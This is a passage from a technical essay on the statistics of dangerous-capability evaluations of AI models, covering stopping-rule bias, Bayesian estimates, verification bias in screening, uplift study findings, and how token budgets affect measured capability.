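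The same paper warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety in uplift studies. It recommends planning for at least 95% power, or a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. If the result isn't significant, researchers should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for completing the core sequence included improvements of more than twofold, so an equivalence test with a twofold limit would not have supported a claim of safety.

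The number of runs needed quickly becomes impractical as harms get rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, which matches the figure in the table. AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough for that, but it provides very little evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. A clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it.

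A better test can help when more runs of the same test can't. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence. The percentages are hypothetical, and to establish them for a real campaign, a developer would have to run it on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

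## Whether the stopping rule should matter at all

Most corrections for a stopping rule depend on runs that never took place. Whitehead's method, for example, uses the planned number of deep runs even when the evaluators stop after the screen. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is a mistake. In their view, once we have the data, the stopping plan adds nothing to what we know about the model.

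### The case for ignoring the rule

Berger and Wolpert defend this view in their book *The Likelihood Principle* (1988). They start from two premises that many of their opponents also accept. The first is that if a summary of the data keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity, the evidence depends only on that summary. The second is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant to the conclusions. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that these premises imply the *likelihood principle*, which says that all of an experiment's evidence about *p* is in the likelihood function. This function gives the probability of the observed data at each possible value of *p*. Only its shape matters, so multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the evidence.

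The probability of 1 success in 20 runs is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹, whether the evaluators always meant to stop at 20 or would have continued after a better score. For the promoted model, any particular sequence with 14 successes in 100 runs has probability p¹⁴(1 − p)⁸⁶. The screen rules out sequences with fewer than 3 successes in the first 20 runs, but this reduces the probability of getting 14 successes in 100 by the same factor at every *p*. With or without the screen, that result is about 2.1 times as probable at a true rate of 0.15 as at 0.10.

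So if the likelihood principle is right, the evidence about *p* doesn't depend on the stopping rule. This claim is called the *stopping rule principle*, and Bayesian methods follow it automatically. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. They multiply it by the likelihood and rescale the result to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution for *p*. The rescaling removes any constant factor that the stopping rule introduced.

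Berger and Wolpert also have an argument that uses frequentists' own standards. Suppose evaluators toss a coin to choose between an ordinary 20-run test and the staged evaluation, and see 1 success in 20. Someone who uses Whitehead's correction would report 0.050 after the ordinary test and 0.060 after the staged one. Reporting 0.055 in both cases would give a smaller average squared error, whatever the true rate. The improvement is tiny here (0.000025), but it is awkward for anyone who thinks the two results should get different estimates.

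### The frequentist reply

The philosopher Deborah Mayo answers some of this in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025; QRPs are questionable research practices). She has long disputed Birnbaum's derivation. She also argues that likelihoods only compare how well hypotheses fit the data and leave out how reliable the method was.

Mayo's main example is a researcher who keeps testing an effect that is really zero until a result is significant, as one eventually will be. Under the stopping rule principle, these data are the same evidence as they would be in a study of fixed size. Mayo notes that this is a problem for some Bayesians too. Peter Armitage pointed out in 1962 that a Bayesian who uses a flat prior in this case will always end up with an interval that excludes the true value.

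Berger and Wolpert reply that anyone who takes an effect of exactly zero seriously should give it some prior probability, whereas a flat prior gives it none. If they do, zero can remain quite plausible even when the average of a very large sample is three standard errors away from it.

Capability testing has a similar problem. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 0.15, and a developer keeps testing until the posterior probability that the rate is 0.15 or more falls below 5%, then clears the model. With unlimited runs, the developer will eventually clear it by mistake. A confidence sequence limits the chance of this error for every possible *p*. The Bayesian analysis instead guarantees that, if the prior is right, no more than 5% of models cleared this way will have a true rate of 0.15 or more.

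A frequentist therefore judges an estimate by how well the method behind it would perform if evaluators repeated the whole procedure on the same model, whatever the model's true rate. A Bayesian judges it by how well it summarises what the prior and this one set of results imply about *p*. Bias averages over results that didn't occur, and *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) points out that such averages have no place in a purely Bayesian analysis.

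Mayo and her opponents also disagree about how much a frequentist has to know about a scientist's intentions. Berger and Wolpert imagine a scientist who gets a significant result but admits that he would have collected more data if the result had been weaker and his grant renewed. They conclude that a frequentist can't interpret the result until the grant decision arrives. Mayo calls this a caricature, because a frequentist has to account for the plan the scientist followed, not for everything he might have been tempted to do. Her answer works well for a written screening rule but less well when a committee decides case by case, since nobody can say what the plan was.

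### A Bayesian estimate after a failed screen

The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* runs, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 1 success in 20 this is 2/22, or about 0.091, and for 14 in 100 it is 15/102, or about 0.147. These figures are the same under any stopping rule that depends only on the observed runs.

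A frequentist would still call this estimate biased. For a model with a true rate of 0.15, it averages 0.112 after a failed screen, which is too low but closer to the true rate than the raw average of 0.074. For a model at 0.30, it averages only 0.126. For a weak model at 0.02, it averages 0.063, about three times the true rate.

These errors cancel if we average over models as well as results. If a developer screens many models whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one in seven will fail, and their true rates will average 0.091. Their raw scores will average 0.05, but their Bayesian estimates will average 0.091, the same as their true rates. No estimator can be right on average at every individual true rate, but the Bayesian one is right on average over the whole population of stopped models, as long as the prior describes that population.

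*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains how much depends on that condition. It discusses a simulation in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder generated 40,000 experiments, half from each of two hypotheses, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds were still accurate. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis had produced the data about 3.5 times as often as the other. But Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can mislead if researchers use a convenient default prior and the true value is fixed somewhere else. They think only someone whose prior closely matches their real beliefs can claim to handle optional stopping fully.

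### Priors from weaker models

A uniform prior describes most dangerous capabilities poorly, since it implies that half of all models succeed more than half the time. A developer is more likely to base a prior on its earlier models. Suppose that 90% of these had a true rate of 0.02 and 10% had a true rate of 0.20. If a new model from the same population gets 1 success in 20, the probability that its true rate is 0.20 is 2.3%, and the Bayesian estimate is 0.024. This estimate is less than half the raw score of 0.05, and it is correct on average for that population.

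But new models tend to be more capable than old ones. If half of the new models have a true rate of 0.20, the same result leaves a 17% chance that the model is strong, and the estimated rate should be 0.051. A developer that kept the old prior would understate the chance that the model is strong by a factor of more than seven.

More data would normally correct the mistake. A strong model would average 16 successes in the 80 deep runs, enough to outweigh either prior. But after a low score, the developer skips the deep runs, so the old prior keeps most of its influence. A data-dependent stopping rule can therefore make a bad prior more harmful, even though the rule has no direct effect on the posterior.

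The posterior can also help set the cut-off. With a uniform prior, the probability that a model's true rate is 0.15 or more is 3% after no successes in 20 runs, 16% after one and 37% after two. If the deep evaluation would reliably identify a dangerous model, skipping it after two successes makes sense only if the loss from a false clearance is less than about 2.7 times the cost of the evaluation. That assumption would be hard to defend for a model that might help someone make a virus. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2014) that many apparent problems with optional stopping come from combining Bayesian inference with a decision rule that ignores costs and benefits.

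Even a Bayesian has reason to study the stopping rule before testing starts. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) argues that the rule affects how well a planned experiment is likely to distinguish between hypotheses, however the data are analysed afterwards. Drug regulators take a similar approach. In draft guidance published in January 2026, the FDA permits purely Bayesian trial designs but expects companies to evaluate in advance how their designs would perform, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

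### When a Bayesian needs to know the rule

The stopping rule principle applies only if the analysis includes whatever information led to the stop. Berger and Wolpert give an example in which a success rate is either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second if the rate is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51, and the experiment ends with the first observation after one minute. If it ends with 60 observations, the successes are weak evidence of which rate is correct, but knowing whether the experiment took a minute or two and a half days would show which one is. Including the arrival times in the data solves this problem.

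Something similar could happen in a capability evaluation. Suppose two models each succeed in 1 of 20 attempts. After reading the transcripts, an expert orders more testing for one model because it nearly succeeded several more times, and stops testing the other because its failed attempts never came close. An analysis that uses only the pass/fail results would give both models the same estimate, although the expert has seen good evidence that they differ. Adding a score for near misses would fix this. Stopping because the budget ran out would not cause this problem, unless the budget depended on how capable people thought the model was.

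Outside readers may know less than the evaluators. If a developer discloses only that a model failed a 20-run screen, readers also need the cut-off to estimate the model's success rate. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 0.091 if the cut-off was 3 successes and 0.136 if it was 5. Gelman adds that success rates may change over time, and the statistical model then has to allow for this. That would apply if evaluators improved their prompts halfway through a test.

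### Stopping when the estimate is precise

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool that uses Bayesian methods to decide when to end an evaluation. AISI had found that fixed compute budgets can understate what newer models can do, and its *Optimal stopping* presents the tool as a way to use fewer runs where results are already clear and more where they aren't. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), cites the stopping rule principle as a key justification.

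The tool has two stopping rules. Under the precision rule, it stops when the *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, is narrow enough, which in the main experiment meant a 97% interval less than 0.05 wide. This rule applies both to repeated runs of one test question and to a model's overall result on a task. Under the stabilisation rule, the tool fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is almost flat, because more data would then add little. If neither rule stops it, the evaluation uses its full budget.

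Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, covering three types of score at low, medium and high performance. The pass/fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o on two question-answering benchmarks. The others used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing benchmark and limited the length of its answers to vary its performance. Each setting had about 200 items with 10 runs per item. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the score at that point with the final score.

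| Type of score | Runs saved | Average saving | Average difference from full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59–84% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Rubric, 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57–97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Every stop was caused by the precision rule or its equivalent for rubric scores, never the stabilisation rule. Pilditch tested the stabilisation rule separately on synthetic data, with much looser settings.

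These are large savings for small changes in the score, but the full score includes the early runs, so the early and full scores will agree to some extent automatically. The intervals are also less reliable than their nominal level, since nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time in a separate simulation of pass/fail tests. Pilditch states that the tool guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage.

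### Rare successes

A precision rule can be dangerous when successes are rare, because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero. So if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of 0.05, the actual interval has to be narrower than 0.01. The tool also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

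The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, since even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it in Appendix B.11 on synthetic pass/fail data with true rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. In the 1% case, the simulated runs had a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 of 2,000 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 used most of the remaining runs and improved the estimate only slightly.

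The early estimate was too high because the tool's default prior is centred on a success rate of 50%. Users can move the centre to match earlier results, which may let the tool stop sooner. Pilditch suggests this for retesting a model whose performance is already known. Moving the centre in this way for a more capable successor would bring back the problem of priors from weaker models.

The test in Appendix B.11 also set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate at the early stop was 2.7%, so the default might not have prevented that stop, if the tool compares the same estimate with its trigger. Pilditch illustrates the danger of stopping too soon with a model that solves hard proofs on 5% of attempts, and the default gives no extra protection at that level either. A developer whose capability threshold corresponds to a success rate of 5% or 15% should probably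 raise the trigger above that rate.

### Precise scores and low scores

The screen in the worked example stops when a score is low, regardless of how uncertain that score is. With a uniform prior, 1 success in 20 attempts gives a 95% credible interval of about 0.01 to 0.24, which is far too wide to satisfy optstop's precision rule.

The psychologist John Kruschke compared several stopping rules in *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) by simulating coin flips. Rules that stopped when the data favoured a conclusion, including Bayesian rules, tended to exaggerate the coin's bias. Stopping at a chosen precision did not noticeably exaggerate it. He warned that the precision of a success rate depends on the rate itself, particularly near 0 or 1. For independent runs, a 97% interval 0.05 wide takes roughly 1,880 runs at a rate of 0.50, 960 at 0.15 and 360 at 0.05. Bad luck therefore still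 shortens the test a little for a model at 0.15, but the resulting bias is only about −0.0007, compared with −0.025 in the worked example, partly because the test is much longer.

If automated runs are cheap, a developer could continue the screen until the estimate reaches a set precision and only then compare the score with a cut-off. With about 960 runs and a cut-off of 0.15, a model with a true rate of 0.15 would score about 0.141 on average when it failed, instead of 0.074. It would still fail about half the time, so the cut-off should be lower than the capability threshold. With a cut-off of 0.125, that model would fail only about 1.5% of the time.

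## When the screen and the deep evaluation measure different things

In the worked example, the deep evaluation consisted of more runs of the screen. But if the screen is a set of virology questions and the deep evaluation is a trial with novices, the two stages don't share a success rate. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 5% of the novices who use it finish the laboratory work, the average of those two percentages is meaningless.

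Evaluators therefore have to report two results, and a screened-out model has only the first. The methods for correcting a screen score still apply to that result, but even a perfectly corrected score measures only how well the model does on the quiz. Evaluators also need to know how well the quiz predicts how much the model would help a novice, and a screen makes that hard to find out.

### Luck that carries over

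A promoted model's deep result still has no stopping-rule bias if it comes from fresh, independent runs. This is true even if strong models tend to do well on both tests, making the scores strongly correlated across models. The bias depends on whether the chance errors in one model's two scores are correlated, and separate runs prevent that correlation.

The errors are correlated if the two stages share data. Drug trials have this problem when doctors use an early outcome to decide whether to continue but care about a later one. In cancer, for example, they may stop a trial because tumours are growing too soon, although the main question is how long patients live. Choodari-Oskooei, Parmar and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates*, model the errors in the two outcomes as jointly normal. It follows from their model that

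bias in second score = r × (SD of second score / SD of screen score) × bias in screen score

where *r* is the correlation between the two errors and SD is the standard deviation, the typical size of each error.

Suppose the experts in a deep evaluation begin by rating the 20 screening transcripts from 0 to 100 for their usefulness to an attacker. The average rating has a standard deviation of 6 points, and its error correlates at 0.5 with the error in the pass rate. For the model with a *p* of 0.15, the screen score is about 0.65 standard deviations too high after promotion, so the average rating is about 2 points too high. If the experts also rated the transcripts of stopped models, those ratings would be about 3 points too low.

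New runs on the same tasks remove only part of the bias. If the screen's 20 tasks happen to suit a model, they will suit it again in the deep evaluation, and the results will overstate its hacking ability in general, though not its ability on those 20 tasks.

Bratton, Phillips and Parmar (2013), in *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes*, simulated tuberculosis trials that could drop a treatment early. In one design, they used patients' eight-week culture results both to decide whether to drop a treatment and to estimate its final effect. For treatments exactly at the null hypothesis, the estimated effect was 4.6 percentage points too low among those dropped and 1.4 points too high among those that continued. When they used culture results for the decision but relapse for the final estimate, the errors fell to 1.3 and 0.1 points. The correlation between relapse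 and the interim result was only about 0.1.

So a proxy screen has a statistical advantage over a short version of the deep test, because little of the chance error in its score carries over into the deep result. But clinical trial researchers seldom correct the bias that remains. Asikanius and colleagues note that adjustments for secondary outcomes exist but are not widely used, and Robertson and colleagues cite a review of health-economic analyses after group-sequential trials, which found that none had made an adjustment.

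Stopping a study because of one outcome can also leave too little data on another. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped early because the vitamin appeared to reduce bleeding in the brain. A later synthesis of the evidence showed that vitamin E raises the risk of sepsis, which the trial had not detected. A model that fails a virology quiz may likewise have another ability that only a long session with a user would reveal.

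### Why the misses stay hidden

Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate a medical test. They usually biopsy men for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above some level, so they learn little about how many men below that level have cancer. This problem, called *verification bias*, affects estimates of the test's *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) and *specificity* (the share of people without it whom the test clears).

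Suppose developers screen 100 models, of which 20 are truly above the capability threshold. The screen has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and the deep evaluation is always correct.

| | Promoted | Screened out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The developers see deep-evaluation results for only the 22 promoted models, 14 of which are dangerous. The screen therefore appears to have caught all the dangerous models, but its real sensitivity is 70%. Its specificity appears to be zero, because all 8 harmless models with a deep result were promoted. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where following up only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

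Data from more promoted models wouldn't show how many dangerous models the screen missed, because deep evaluations of promoted models can reveal false alarms but not false clearances. The data are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 78 dangerous models among those screened out, so the screen's sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. The developers can learn that 8 of the 22 promotions were unnecessary, and they may respond by raising the cut-off.

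Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification bias in 1983. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) explains that it uses Bayes' theorem to apply the disease rates among verified patients to unverified patients with the same test result. This requires verifying at least some patients who test negative. The paper also mentions a Bayesian method for studies that verify none of them, but it depends on an estimate of how common the disease is. A developer using that method would need to estimate what share of its models are dangerous, which is what its evaluations are meant to establish.

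The correction can be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. Among the people biopsied, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. At the same rates, there would be about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

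### Promoting some models at random

Developers can learn what the screen misses by giving a deep evaluation to a random sample of the models it screens out. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for software that searches medical records for a disease. Reviewers read the charts of every patient the software flags and a random sample of the others, then scale up the number of misses in the sample to estimate the total.

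In the example with 100 models, a random fifth of the 78 is about 16. The estimates are

estimated misses = (78/16) × misses found

estimated sensitivity = 14 / (14 + estimated misses)

The estimated number of misses is unbiased. The sample contains 1.23 of the 6 missed models on average, and multiplying by 78/16 gives 6. But an actual sample contains a whole number of them:

| Misses found in 16 | Chance | Estimated misses in 78 | Estimated sensitivity |
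|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 4.9 | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 9.8 | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 14.6 | 49% |
| 4 or more | 1.4% | 19.5 or more | 42% or less |

About one time in four, the developers find no misses and the screen still looks perfect. The estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of 4.7, when the true number is 6. The sensitivity estimate is also biased upward, averaging about 74% instead of 70%, because the estimated misses are in its denominator.

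Reporting an interval is more honest than reporting the estimate alone. If the developers find one miss, the exact 95% interval for the number of missed models is 1 to 21, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 40% and 93%. If they find none, the screen could still have missed as many as 14 dangerous models, which would mean it caught only half. This check requires 16 deep evaluations on top of the original 22. Promoting half of the 78 would halve the standard deviation to about 2.4, but it would remove much of the reason for having a screen.

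The imprecision is hard to avoid because a good screen misses few cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if doctors find two cancers among the 40 people with normal scans, and 87% if they find one. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

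Developers can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 26 of the 78 models scored just below the cut-off and these include 5 of the 6 misses. If the developers randomly promote 10 of those 26 and 6 of the other 52, and scale up the results from each group separately, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 4.7 to 3.8. Tang and colleagues found that this kind of allocation reduced errors when misses were concentrated in certain groups but helped little when the risk signal was weak. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the idea of measuring everything cheaply and a subsample properly to work by Tenenbein in 1970, which chose the sizes of the two samples to balance cost against precision.

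The choice has to be random, however. If an expert picks the 16 most suspicious models and they include all 6 misses, scaling up gives an estimate of 29 misses and a sensitivity of 32%. Experts should still test the models that worry them, since finding a dangerous model matters more than estimating a rate, but developers need to count those models separately and draw the random sample from the rest. OpenAI's periodic deeper dives could supply this sample if the company chose some of the models at random.

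Tang and colleagues assume that chart review always gives the right answer, but deep evaluations can be wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds that a novice would complete the core sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. They averaged 6.6 with the model Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, and even that difference was not statistically significant. If a deep evaluation detects only half of the dangerous models, the developers will on average estimate 3 misses rather than 6. The screen's sensitivity will look about the same, because the deep evaluation also fails to detect half of the promoted dangerous models.

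Few developers have 100 models to test. Most would probably have to combine results from several years of model versions or share results with one another, and the screen's sensitivity may change in the meantime.

### What benchmarks predict about uplift

Without random promotion, the best available evidence comes from studies of people using models with known benchmark results. In biology, these studies have conflicting findings.

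Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on three biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so a screen using those benchmarks would have sent the models on to deep evaluation. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core laboratory sequence. In fact, 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all tasks pooled together, the estimated improvement was a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

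The benchmark scores didn't lead to completed work for several reasons. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write benchmark questions in technical language.

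Computer-based studies find more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Access to AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for experts.

That study also compared assisted novices with the models working alone. An automated screen measures only the models' performance alone, which was usually better. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 alone, while novices using them scored 0.253. A screen based on the model's own score would overstate what those novices could do, which is the safer error. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. That result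 is less reliable because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers ended data collection on that test early.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials and finds a similar spread. An Anthropic trial reported uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, but an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. These figures come from different tasks, users and models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing them directly.

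*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a reason to expect quiz scores to be only loosely related to real danger. It treats a biological attack as a series of stages and multiplies their probabilities of success. Most existing tests cover planning and some of the technical knowledge. If the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed, even a large improvement in planning may barely change the overall probability. But if a model also helps with the physical stages, the overall probability could rise a lot with little change in the quiz score.

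The same paper compares short hacking puzzles with a complete simulated attack on a network. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and completed the full attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Assuming six independent stages, each with a 73% success rate, would have led to a prediction of about 15% for the full attack. A model working on a long task can retry a step that fails, so multiplying the success rates of the stages can greatly underestimate its chance of completing the task.

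Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, even the deep results are uncertain. The exact 95% intervals for Mythos Preview (0.26 to 0.88) and GPT-5.5 (0.03 to 0.56) overlap considerably. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) provides even weaker evidence about people, since it centers on one engineer with no hacking experience who used an AI framework in a competition.

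The two largest biology studies of novices cited here, one in the laboratory and one on a computer, both used leading models of their time. They can show that a model with a high benchmark score sometimes helps less than expected, but not how often a model with a low score helps more than expected, so this evidence has its own form of verification bias. A more useful trial for setting a cut-off would give similar novices the same tasks with several models, including some that had failed the screen.

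## Which assumptions about the stopping rule fail in practice

The worked example follows a written rule, and both stages test the same model on the same kind of task with the same elicitation. Under those conditions, a model with a *p* of 0.15 scores 0.074 on average after a stop, which is 0.076 too low, and the unconditional bias is −0.025. Real evaluations break most of these conditions, and some of the resulting errors are larger than the bias that the trial methods correct.

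### The rule is fixed and known

Most of the trial corrections require a cut-off and a number of runs that are set in advance and stay fixed. Developers leave many of these decisions to committees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

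Discretion can reduce the bias. If experts send a third of the failed screens on to the deep evaluation regardless of score, the covariance drops by a third and the bias shrinks from −0.025 to −0.017. But readers who don't know the rule can't tell how likely a false clearance was, since that depends heavily on the cut-off.

Unrecorded looks at the data make the bias worse. Suppose the evaluators in the worked example also check the results after 10 runs and stop if there are no successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.15 has no successes in 10 runs about 20% of the time, and in some of those cases it would have passed the check at run 20. The chance of a stop rises from 40% to 44%, the average score after a stop falls from 0.074 to 0.048, and the unconditional bias grows to −0.039. Someone who corrects the published score only for the look at 20 runs will correct it by too little.

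Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and that they often share a single access point with usage caps. If time runs out regardless of the scores, the missing runs make the result less precise but don't bias the runs that took place. A shorter deep evaluation slightly raises a promoted model's pooled score, but the deep runs alone stay unbiased. Deadlines cause a more serious problem when testers spend their few days on whichever models look strongest, because the cut-off for one model then depends on how well the others did and can't be specified in advance.

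Confidence sequences remain valid in all of these cases, while repeated intervals remain valid only if the number of looks at the data was planned. A good log also helps. The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool, optstop, records every stopping decision and the reason for it, which lets readers check the institute's claimed savings.

### Elicitation stays the same

Developers seldom put as much effort into a screen as into a deep evaluation. Promoted models may get better tools, more time per attempt and experts who refine the prompts. The two stages then measure different success rates even if the tasks are identical. One easily measured part of this effort is the number of *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that evaluators allow per attempt.

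McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much that limit matters. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, had each model summarise its earlier work when its context window was nearly full, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without it. On the four pass/fail benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

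| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
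| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages have wide margins of about 11 and 10 points either way. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

McFadyen and colleagues also used existing data on 71 short hacking tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

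In its summary, AISI also reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The table shows only small gains for these benchmarks because it measures from the top of the usual range of limits, while AISI measured from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of that range. A screen designed to save money could easily use a limit that low.

Newer models gain the most from larger token budgets. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A screen that looks for improvement over an earlier model, as Anthropic's did until it changed its policy, would therefore miss part of the improvement if it used a small budget.

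The gains may be smaller in kinds of misuse where feedback is slow. On Humanity's Last Exam, they averaged 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers usually find out quickly whether a break-in worked, but a novice growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step failed. Results for hacking vary too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, but far from uniformly. They brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive skills. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget, and may have been spending its tokens unproductively.

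To compare this with the stopping bias, suppose a model succeeds 15% of the time with the screen's budget and 27% with the deep evaluation's. This 12-point gap is about the average gain on FrontierMath. The screen stops this model 40% of the time, but would stop it only 6% of the time with the larger budget. When the screen stops the model, its average score is 7.4%, which is 19.6 points below the 27% rate. Weak elicitation accounts for 12 of those points and bad luck for the other 7.6. The unconditional bias grows from −2.5 to −8.8 points.

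The estimators and intervals in the previous sections don't fix this, because they all estimate the success rate under the screen's budget. For this model, the ordinary upper limit is below 0.27 whenever the screen has 0 or 1 successes. That happens in 18% of evaluations, but a 95% interval should allow it in only 2.5%.

Developers could give the screen the same budget per attempt as the deep evaluation and save money by making fewer attempts. They could also record how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its final score, as McFadyen and colleagues did, which shows whether it would have succeeded under a lower limit. Doing this on deep runs would show how many successes the screen's limit would have cut off, but only for promoted models, unless developers also promote a random sample of those that fail the screen. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget performance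 from lower-budget runs.

### The model stays the same

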